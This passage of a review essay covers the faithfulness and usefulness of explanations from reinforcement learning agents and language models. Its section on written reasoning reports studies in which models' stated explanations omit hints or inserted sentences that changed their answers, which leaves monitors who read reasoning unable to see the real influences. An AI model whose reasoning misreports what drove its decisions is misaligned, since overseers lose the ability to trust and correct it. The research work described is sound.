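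Agreement was much better in a simpler network that processed each word separately, with a tau of about 0.67 for gradients on the film reviews. In the main network, each word's representation also contains information about the words around it, so a high weight on a word may reflect its neighbours. A bright spot on an agent's attention map may likewise reflect its surroundings.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the weights, keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling them at random often made little difference to the output, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering, and often found some. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction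 was the same. The clearest exception was in predictions for patients with diabetes, which did change with the weights, probably because a few words were strong evidence.

Different weights can produce the same weighted sum. Suppose three words have the values 4, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give a sum of 2, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. A map of the first set of weights would highlight the first and third words, while a map of the second set would highlight only the second word.

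Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text and no trained network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be an explanation without being the only one, and they proposed four tests.

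1. They fixed all the weights at the same value. If the network does just as well, the attention isn't needed and its weights can't explain much. This happened on two news tasks, which they then dropped.
2. They trained eight networks from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. The variation was small for single sentences from film reviews but large for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights for those patients less surprising.
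3. They used the trained weights in a simpler network that processes each word alone. If the weights carry real information about which words matter, they should help it.
4. They trained a complete second network to copy the original's outputs while using weights as different as possible.

On film reviews, the second network matched the original's accuracy with substantially different weights, although it couldn't make them differ as much as Jain and Wallace's search had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave weights from such networks to the simpler network. The table gives F1 scores, which measure accuracy and have a maximum of 1.

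| Task | Original network | Original network, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, second network's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

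On three of the four tasks, the original weights were far more useful than the alternatives, so they evidently contain information about which words matter. But the second network's success also supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that a network can reach the same predictions with quite different weights. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Wiegreffe and Pinter also caution against treating attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction.

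Removing the input that received the most attention is a more direct test. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations* describes work by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance to see how soon the decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with gradients identified the important words better than attention alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses a similar test on legal cases, checking whether the prediction changes when the sentences that received the most attention are removed.

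All these results concern built-in attention in text models, not in reinforcement learning agents. The same arithmetic applies to the Atari agent of Mott and colleagues, which has 540 weights for each query but only 184 numbers in each answer, so many sets of weights would give exactly the same answer. Sharp maps are harder to replace than hazy ones, because when one location has nearly all the weight, a very different set of weights can give the same answer only if a blend of other locations happens to reproduce that location's values.

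### Stories about bright patches

People usually want to know more than where the important pixels are. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with an additional experiment. None of the nine claims that relied on attention maps had one.

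They then tested three claims of their own on trained agents, using versions of Breakout and Amidar in which they could change the game state directly. Most saliency methods blur or recolour pixels, which can produce pictures the game would never show. Moving an object in the game produces a normal picture, so the agent's response is easier to interpret.

In Breakout, a bright patch over a gap in the bricks suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the patch grew fainter when they moved left and stronger when they moved right, and moving the ball and paddle with them didn't restore it. The brightness seemed to depend heavily on the tunnel's position.

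In Amidar, where the player travels along passages and avoids enemies, the map often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player. The researchers froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent played worse, to different degrees, but the score's brightness followed almost the same course as before. The map correctly marked the score as important but didn't show how the agent used it. Changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward, between 0.041 and 0.274.

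The third claim came from the researchers' impression that nearby enemies were brighter than distant ones, as expected if the agent had learned to avoid them. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no substantial relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference to their brightness.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't establish them. All the maps in these experiments were post hoc, so the results don't show that built-in attention would fail the same tests. But a claim based on a built-in map, such as the idea that Nikulin and colleagues' agent valued shooting through tunnels, would still need a separate experiment to test it.

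### Reasoning in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer or act. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewarded correct answers and the right format without directly considering what the reasoning said. That reward does not require the reasoning to describe accurately how the model reached its answer.

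The text is more directly connected to the decision than the sentences from Kim and colleagues' driving model, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. The computation that produces the answer can therefore use the text, but experiments are needed to determine whether the answer depends on it.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models. They used 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and chose one item per list that the models nearly always included. The inserted sentence told the model to leave that item out and gave either a hostile reason, such as hatred of humans, or a mild one, such as pseudoscientists misusing Einstein's name. The researchers then asked the model why the item was missing, and a language model judged whether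 the reply gave the inserted reason. The table combines results from 45,000 lists and 30,000 replies.

| Model | Item listed, nothing inserted | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, mild reason | Reply gives hostile reason | Reply gives mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

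The written reasoning can clearly change the answer. The explanations written after the decision were much less faithful and often gave an unrelated reason, such as a wish to include a range of scientific fields. A model's explanations can therefore differ greatly in faithfulness depending on whether it writes them before or after the decision.

But the researchers wrote the inserted sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model relies on reasoning of its own. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this by cutting the reasoning short. For a text of T tokens, let p_k be the probability of the final answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is

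CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the reasoning has four tokens and the final probability is 0.9. If the probability was already 0.9 after the first token, CIR is 0. If it stayed at 0.3 until the last token, each of the first three terms is about 0.205 (using natural logarithms), so CIR is about 0.15.

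A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough to follow. The program deletes the answer from the text and uses another language model to infer it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if the two answers match.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 tasks with rewards for correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the reasoning probably contributed little.

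Changing the training can reduce these failures. Showing the model a few good examples before reinforcement learning raised scores on both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also raised the scores, and accuracy was the same as when only answers were rewarded. Designers can therefore train for faithful written reasoning to some extent, although a model could score well on both measures and still leave out a factor that influenced it.

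The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning. The first used probes, small networks that predict the answer from the model's internal activity. The second made the model answer early, and the third asked another language model to find the answer in the text so far. On questions that mainly required recall, the probes and early answers were accurate long before the text gave an answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved more gradually.

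For DeepSeek-R1, the probe improved faster than the text reader by 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so the text lagged somewhat even on hard questions. Sudden realisations and changes of direction appeared in the text almost only when the probe's prediction also shifted considerably during the same response.

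These results fit together if text can have two roles. On an easy question, a model may settle on its answer early and write reasoning that it doesn't need, yet still follow an inserted sentence that contradicts the answer. On a hard question, it may need the text to reach an answer, but even then the text could help by providing extra computation rather than through its meaning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore recommends experiments that change the text while keeping the amount of computation fixed.

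*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reports that replacing a navigation model's written reasoning changed its decisions. A second test kept the reasoning plausible but reversed the direction in its conclusion, to check that the model wasn't just copying words such as "right". This refinement is useful, though a model that copied only the final direction would presumably respond the same way.

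### Influences the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can affect an answer and still leave out other things that influenced it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) measured how often models mention such influences. Young gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to a stolen answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

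Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of the 10,276 such cases with written hints. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The rate also varied by hint: models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

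The exact figures depend on the method of judging. Young's main results come from a language model's judgments, while a second method, which used a key-phrase search followed by other models, gave 82.6% overall. Some models may also have switched to the suggested answer for unrelated reasons, in which case there was no influence to report. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. People who monitor such models by reading their reasoning may therefore miss influences that it doesn't mention.

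### Concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck makes an agent decide using only the values of named concepts, but those values can also carry other information, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a gridworld agent has only two concepts, "monster ahead" and "gold above", each with a value between 0 and 1. Half the time there is a treasure at the end of a corridor, which neither concept represents.

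During training, the network that computes the concepts could learn to output 0.90 for "monster ahead" when the treasure is there and 0.98 when it isn't. A person would read both values as "yes", but the policy could use the difference to go right for the treasure in the first case and up for the gold in the second. The displayed concepts would be the same in both cases, so they wouldn't explain why the action changed.

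Without this leak, the best the agent can do is always take the gold, for a return of 2. The leak raises its average return to (3.63 + 2) / 2, or about 2.8. If the designer penalises the squared error of each concept, the leak adds only about 0.005 to the penalty on average. Training that rewards both accurate concepts and a high return can therefore favour leakage.

One test is to round each concept's value to exactly 1 or 0 before it reaches the policy. If the agent's choices change, the policy was using information in the small differences that rounding removed. Rounding the values permanently would prevent this particular leak, but concepts could then no longer express degrees, such as how close the monster is.

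The agents of Delfosse and colleagues avoid the leak differently, by computing their concepts with fixed formulas that training can't alter. Even so, their Pong agent used the opponent's paddle as a substitute for the ball. The concept was accurate and the tree used it exactly as written, but a reader who assumed the agent was responding to the opponent for its own sake would have misunderstood its strategy.

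### What happens below a readable plan

A plan labels each subtask, but the network that carries it out may not do exactly what the label suggests. Suppose the gridworld agent's plan is "get past the monster, then reach the treasure". The network for the first subtask could have learned only to move right three times. The plan would correctly show which network was active, but the label would describe the designer's intention better than the network's behaviour. Moving the monster to another part of the grid would expose the difference.

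DeepSynth's chart also doesn't explain how the agent chooses between routes. When two arrows lead out of a state, the neural network chooses between them, so a person can see afterwards which route the agent took but can't read a reason for it. The networks also learn from the value of later stages, so the network that guides the agent to the ladder partly learns to get it there in a way that helps with the key. "Reach the ladder" correctly describes what ends the subtask, but only part of what the network has learned to maximise.

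SDRL comes closer to checking its labels because its meta-controller measures how reliably each controller completes its subtask. A high success rate shows only that the controller usually completes it under training conditions, and the controller may still fail in a different layout.

### Groups that exist only in a plot

With inspection, the analyst can introduce errors that weren't in the agent. Plots made with t-SNE are a common source. The method starts with a list of numbers for each recorded moment, such as the activity of 256 neurons, and gives each moment a dot on a flat plot. It then compares two measures of closeness for moments i and j:

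p(j given i) is proportional to exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

q(i, j) is proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

Here x is the original list and y is the position of the dot. The program averages the first measure over both directions, then moves the dots until the two measures match as closely as possible. It chooses each σᵢ so that every moment has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity.

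If the original data form one even cloud and the perplexity is 5, each dot has strong ties to only about five others. Its ties to the rest of the cloud are weak, so slight clumps that arose by chance can become separate islands. Because σᵢ adapts to how crowded each region is, the size of an island and the distance between two islands may mean very little.

An analyst who sees islands will look for what their members have in common, and may well find something. But successive frames of a game are nearly identical, for example, so an island may contain a few seconds of one game and not reflect a strategy. A chart built from such clusters, like the one by Zahavy and colleagues, would show a false group as a readable box with arrows leading in and out.

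Analysts can repeat the plot with different perplexities and starting positions, and make another from artificial data with the same spread but no groups. They can also measure the distances between the original lists. An even simpler check for the agent with a key-value memory is whether it puts most of the weight on the same key across the moments in an island.

### Changing the game and the neuron

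A group or neuron that passes these checks still needs an interpretation. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating the concept, what the agent has learned about it and the resulting behaviour, so that an experiment could prove the interpretation wrong. They developed this form for saliency maps, but it also suits inspection.

If a neuron in the gridworld agent becomes active just before the agent reaches the monster, an analyst might claim that the neuron detects the monster and makes the agent more cautious. On the original grid, the neuron could instead be detecting the third square of the corridor. The analyst can test this by moving the monster to another square and checking whether the activity follows it.

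This wouldn't yet show that the neuron affects the agent's choices, because a network can contain information it doesn't use. The analyst also needs to set the neuron's activity by hand while keeping the grid the same. If high activity makes the agent turn back and low activity makes it carry on, this supports the second half of the claim. Changing a different neuron by the same amount provides a comparison, since any large disturbance might alter the action.

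The change to the game has to alter only the factor being tested. Moving the agent, for example, changes its distance from the treasure as well as from the monster. Atrey and colleagues also warn that their method works less well when repeated changes are made to agents with a memory, because these agents may still be responding to the previous change. This warning applies to Mott and colleagues' attention agent and to neural circuit policies, whose neurons carry activity over from one moment to the next. The analyst should therefore restart these agents from the same recorded state before each test.

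### Standards for calling an explanation faithful

A generated explanation needs evidence that it is linked to the agent's decision. For an attention map, changing the bright regions should affect the action more than changing dim regions of the same size, and very different attention weights should not lead to the same action. For written reasoning, changing the meaning while keeping the amount of text constant should change the action accordingly, and the text should mention influences that experiments have shown to matter. Reward components that add up to the Q-values are already linked to the decision because the agent chooses by their total, but they may still predict future rewards incorrectly.

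When an agent uses a readable representation to choose its actions, the explanation is linked to the decision by design. The designer still has to show that the labels are accurate. Each concept should carry only the information its name describes, and the network for each subtask should still direct the agent toward that subtask's stated goal when the environment's layout changes.

Conclusions drawn from inspection need the most evidence, because the agent's design does nothing to guarantee that they are correct. The pattern an analyst finds should still appear under a different plotting method, and the analyst's interpretation of it should correctly predict what happens when the game is altered. If the conclusion is about why the agent acts, altering the neurons involved should also change the action. Annasamy and Sycara tested their interpretation by altering the game, so their conclusion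 is better supported than many claims based on finished explanations.

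## What people learn and what it costs the agent

An explanation must teach people something as well as be faithful, but few researchers who build explainable agents check whether theirs does. In the appendix to his review, Bekkemoen marks only nine of the 61 intrinsic studies as including a user study.

| Group | Studies listed | With a user study | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic, generation | 43 | 7 | 16% |
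| Intrinsic, representation | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Intrinsic, inspection | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Interpretable agents | 18 | 2 | 11% |
| Post hoc | 108 | 31 | 29% |

(The study by Rietz and colleagues counts twice.)

These numbers don't justify ranking the three ways of conveying an explanation. Two of the seven user studies for generation are about the system by Olson and colleagues that draws altered Atari frames, which works on an already trained agent. Without them, generation has five user studies in 41 and representation has two in 16, or about 12% each. The lack of user studies for inspection is weak evidence of a difference, because if every study had a 15% chance of including one, a group of three would have none about 61% of the time. Inspection can be tested on people, as 7 of the 22 post hoc inspection studies did, including six of the seven interactive systems for exploring a trained agent.

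The gaps within the groups are more worrying. None of the 16 intrinsic studies of feature importance, the largest subcategory, tested its maps on people. The only two representation studies that included a user study concern reward functions. The review lists no user study of an intrinsic method for merging states or dividing a task into subtasks, even though the whole case for those methods is that people can read the result.

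A mark can also stand for very different kinds of test. Kim and colleagues asked three judges whether sentences about driving were correct. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi had players repair a faulty Mario bot. Bewley and Lecue had 62 people compare pairs of episodes and measured how well agents learned from the resulting reward trees. That tests the tree as a way of collecting preferences but doesn't show whether the participants could have read one.

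Wells and Bednarz (2021) reviewed 25 studies in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* and already identified the lack of user studies and the prevalence of toy examples as main limitations. Sixteen of the 25 studies used video games.

### Reward bars and saliency maps in a tank game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran the most informative of the nine studies, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants were still hardly typical of the public, since 63 were studying engineering and 97 had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

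The researchers built their own game so that everyone would see the same few choices. A tank sits in the middle of a map divided into quadrants, and each turn it must attack an object in one quadrant. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, so a good attack now can shorten the game later.

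The agent kept separate Q-values for six types of reward, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. There were four groups of participants:

- The control group saw only the game and the score.
- The second group also saw saliency maps.
- The third saw bars showing the expected reward of each type for each possible attack.
- The fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

Only the bars are an intrinsic explanation. A program made the maps by altering one property of an object, such as turning a friend into an enemy or changing its health by 30%, and measuring how much each Q-value changed. This method works on any trained agent with such Q-values, so the maps are post hoc, and the fourth group received both kinds of explanation.

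Participants worked through 14 decisions, with up to 12 minutes for the first and eight for each of the rest. For each decision, they predicted which object the tank would attack and gave a reason, then saw what it did and their group's explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words. Their descriptions earned 25% for each of four ideas: that the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies and not friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. The researchers also added a little for finer points and deducted a little for mistakes.

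In the table, F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the explanations had no effect. The last column is calculated from F and the number of participants.

| Comparison of description scores | F | p | Share of the variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 8.37 | 0.005 | 12% |
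| Everyone with bars against everyone without | 6.45 | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone with maps against everyone without | 3.00 | 0.086 | 2% |

Anderson and colleagues report that only people with both reward bars and maps did significantly better than the control group. About half of the people with bars also had maps, so the second row is not evidence that bars work by themselves.

The written answers show more clearly what the bars contributed. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent maximises its score, 36 had seen the bars. The bars also exposed a fault. The trained agent seemed never to attack a friend unless it had no other option, yet many of its estimates for attacking an enemy included a large penalty for hurting friends. Because it had learned with SARSA, its estimates reflected the random moves it made during training. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had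 seen the bars. If half the participants saw bars, that would happen by chance about once in 256 times. But more than 50 of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars didn't mention the fault.

The evidence that the maps had a special benefit is weak. Anderson and colleagues point out that 10 of the 15 people who noticed a change in the agent's behaviour near death had seen maps. Half the participants saw maps, so 10 or more of the 15 would have seen them by chance about 15% of the time.

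People who could describe the agent were not reliably better at predicting its actions. Success varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over time. The group given both explanations described the agent's aims best, but *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper on the same experiment, reports that this group predicted worse than every other group in some situations. Its members also reported a disproportionately high mental workload compared with the other groups.

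### Predicting where a rocket lands

The method by Fukuchi and colleagues is meant solely to help people predict an agent's next movements, which it describes with labels taken from an expert's instructions. They tested it on only nine male students, five of whom saw the label and four of whom did not. The students watched 20 recordings of a rocket and had to say after the first 20 of 80 frames where it would land. The ground was flattened and the flags were removed so that nobody could see the intended landing site.

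The two groups differed significantly in only two of the 20 recordings. In one, the rocket fell in a straight line and then swerved far to the right. The label had pointed to the right from the start, so the students who saw it made better predictions. The other recording showed the gentle drift to the left that the labels did not show, and students who saw the labels made worse predictions than those who had no explanation.

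Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce two or more significant results by chance about 26% of the time, if the tests were independent. The harmful case is still plausible, because the students made the kind of mistake the label would suggest. The simulated forecast was perfect and only the labels were misleading, so a person who reads the summary can be misled even when the agent's information is accurate.

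### User studies since the review

Newer studies have recruited more people, but they provide little evidence about intrinsic methods. The largest, in *xSRL* (2024), had 270 participants in nine groups of 30. It covers three agents that researchers had modified to be safer, and three kinds of explanation: local (single decisions), global (the whole policy), and both together. xSRL explains agents that other algorithms produced, so it is best treated as post hoc.

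| Explanation | Correct answers about unsafe agents | Correct answers about safe agents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Global | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Adding local explanations to global ones made no difference for the unsafe agents, which people most need to recognise, and added 3.7 percentage points for the safe agents. The percentages are consistent with 270 answers per cell. If so, the gain was ten answers. Anderson and colleagues found that people needed two explanations together, whereas here the second hardly helped. The experiments used different explanations, questions and tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither justifies a general rule about combining explanations.

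*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) reports a clearer gain. Each participant saw a search-and-rescue scenario with explanations from both the new method and a baseline, and answered questions about when the agents would do a task, why they had not done it, and what could happen next. People answered significantly more questions correctly with the new method, on every type of question. The paper attributes this to the explanations distinguishing what is certain from what is uncertain. This method, too, appears to be post hoc, since it explains existing policies, and it deals with teams of agents, which Bekkemoen's review excludes.

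*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 37 people received explanations and 33 did not. The trial separates four things that researchers often conflate, namely whether people can identify the cause of a failure, how satisfied they are, how much they trust the agent, and how hard they have to think. The tank game suggests that improving one of these may not improve the others. Trust is a particularly awkward target because more of it is an improvement only when the agent deserves it. Such a method is intrinsic only if the agent itself uses the world model, a learned model of its environment, to choose actions.

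*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) compares explanations using a different task, in which users identify the agent's goal. This task would suit intrinsic and post hoc methods equally well. It would also reveal misunderstandings that action prediction can miss, such as mistaking the gridworld agent that seeks the treasure for the one that only goes right.

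None of these experiments compares a generated explanation with a readable part of the same agent, or with a session of analysis. A fair comparison would also have to fix the time available. Eight minutes is plenty for reading a sentence and may be enough for a chart of five states, but an analyst would barely have started on a 19-neuron circuit. In their review of human-centred evaluation, Dorsch and Moll likewise emphasise task complexity and explanation format.

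### Measuring interpretability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, and Bekkemoen finds that most researchers don't run them. He uses Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation. Functionally grounded evaluation, the cheapest, is a computation, such as counting the parts of an explanation or measuring how often a simple model agrees with the agent. Human-grounded evaluation tests people on simplified tasks, like the tank game. Application-grounded evaluation tests the intended users on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.

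*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) aims to make evaluation without human participants more systematic. It turns policies into programs, which gives very different policies a common form for measurement. This step is post hoc because it happens after training, but the same measurements could apply to an agent written as a program from the start. The scores for how well neurons separate the factors of a task serve a similar purpose for agents built for inspection.

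Measures such as policy length are repeatable and allow comparisons across hundreds of policies, but a policy can score well on them without helping anyone understand it. The one-line formula for mountain car is about as short as a policy can be, and anyone with a calculator can work out the next action, yet a reader may still have no idea why the cart is rolling backwards. People could learn more from a longer program with named steps even if it scored worse, but only a test with people would show this.

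### Does a built-in explanation improve the agent?

Bekkemoen writes that performance is "often positively affected or unchanged". This is easier to defend than the summary that immediately follows, that intrinsic methods increase performance and post hoc methods don't affect it. Elsewhere in the review, he writes that attention modules can hamper an agent. He also suggests that researchers do less intrinsic work because it is harder, and gives possible damage to performance as an example.

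For the favourable claim he names 11 studies. All 11 are generation studies, so they say nothing about readable representations or agents built for inspection. He describes two of them as merely matching other agents or avoiding a loss in most cases. In others, something besides the explanation could account for the gain:

- Fukuchi and colleagues' agents learn faster because an expert gives them instructions during training. An agent could follow the instructions and never explain anything.
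- Kim and colleagues trained their text network after freezing the driving controller, so the sentences could not have improved the driving.
- Mott and colleagues' agent had a higher median score than a network without attention but won no more games than it lost.

The best test of how explainability affects performance changes only the part of the agent that provides the explanation. Nikulin and colleagues came close to this by adding a module to an existing network. The module reduced performance little or not at all as long as its maps were coarse.

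Results from studies of representation are also mixed. DeepSynth's gains in Montezuma's Revenge depended on both its chart and its bonus for touching new objects. Akrour and colleagues' robots performed worse than neural networks because their lists of examples were kept short for readability, and longer lists closed much of the gap.

Selective reporting could make explainable agents look better than they are. Suppose 40 groups each build one, and half of the agents beat the standard agent while half do worse. If all 20 successful groups publish but only five of the others do, 80% of the papers will report an improvement. Bekkemoen included only peer-reviewed work and didn't test for this kind of bias, so its size is unknown. A milder bias can arise even if every group publishes, because a team can tune its own design far longer than the baseline or choose games that suit it. Mott and colleagues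 reported all 57 of their games, and theirs is the result that shows the explainable and standard agents performing about equally.

The evidence suggests that building in an explanation doesn't have to harm an agent, and that a structure suited to the task can help it a great deal. But a designer can't assume either outcome for a new task.

### Retraining, algorithms and human labour

Anyone who already has a good agent also has to retrain it. This takes computing time, but the bigger problem may be that retraining produces a different policy. The explanation therefore describes the new agent, and the owner has to repeat any safety tests that the old one passed.

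The results also depend on the learning algorithm. Bekkemoen warns that nobody knows how an intrinsic method will perform with an algorithm its designers didn't try, whereas a post hoc method is separate from training. The algorithm can change the explanation as well as the score. The paranoia in the tank game came from SARSA, and a method that learns the best policy's values, without the exploratory moves, might have produced quite different bars for an agent that behaved much the same way.

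The burdens, and who bears them, differ considerably between subcategories. The examples in the table come from particular studies and may not be typical.

| Subcategory | Addition to the agent or its training | Human work | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | An attention module | Interpreting the maps | Mixed; sharp maps lowered scores for Nikulin and colleagues |
| Expected outcome | Separate forecasts for each reward or feature | Choosing reward types or features | Eventually about equal on Lin and colleagues' two standard tasks |
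| Intended behaviour | A record of instructions and a way to simulate the future | Expert instruction during training | Instructions can speed up learning |
| Textual justification | A text network, or templates | Thousands of written reasons, or hand-made features | None where the text network comes after the controller |
| Important states | A lazy action and a penalty | Working out why a state matters | From 80% to about 200% of the standard score in games Jacq and colleagues highlight |
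| Generative modelling | Networks that compress and redraw the state | Comparing frames and spotting unrealistic ones | None for systems that work on finished agents |
| Task decomposition | A planner or chart, with several controllers | Naming objects or writing rules | Large gains on some long tasks, none on some short ones |
| Reward function | A readable reward, such as a tree | About an hour of comparisons for one tree | Close to the original reward with a program's comparisons; two failures in four with people's |
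| State abstraction | A short list of states or examples | Pruning the list and checking that it makes sense | Worse when Akrour and colleagues kept the list short |
| Exploratory analysis | A memory of keys, or a very small network | Plotting, forming hypotheses and testing them | Higher score in Ms. Pacman for the memory agent, at about half the training speed |

A designer chooses the reward types once, before training, and every later explanation uses them without extra work. But an analyst who has worked out what a neuron does may have to start again after the next round of training. Readers also have to spend time on each new explanation. In the tank game, people spent up to two hours on 14 decisions.

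Post hoc methods have a drawback too, since they usually need a simulator or stored records. A designer can also combine the two approaches, because most post hoc techniques work on intrinsically explainable agents. Anderson and colleagues, for example, drew a saliency map for each reward bar.
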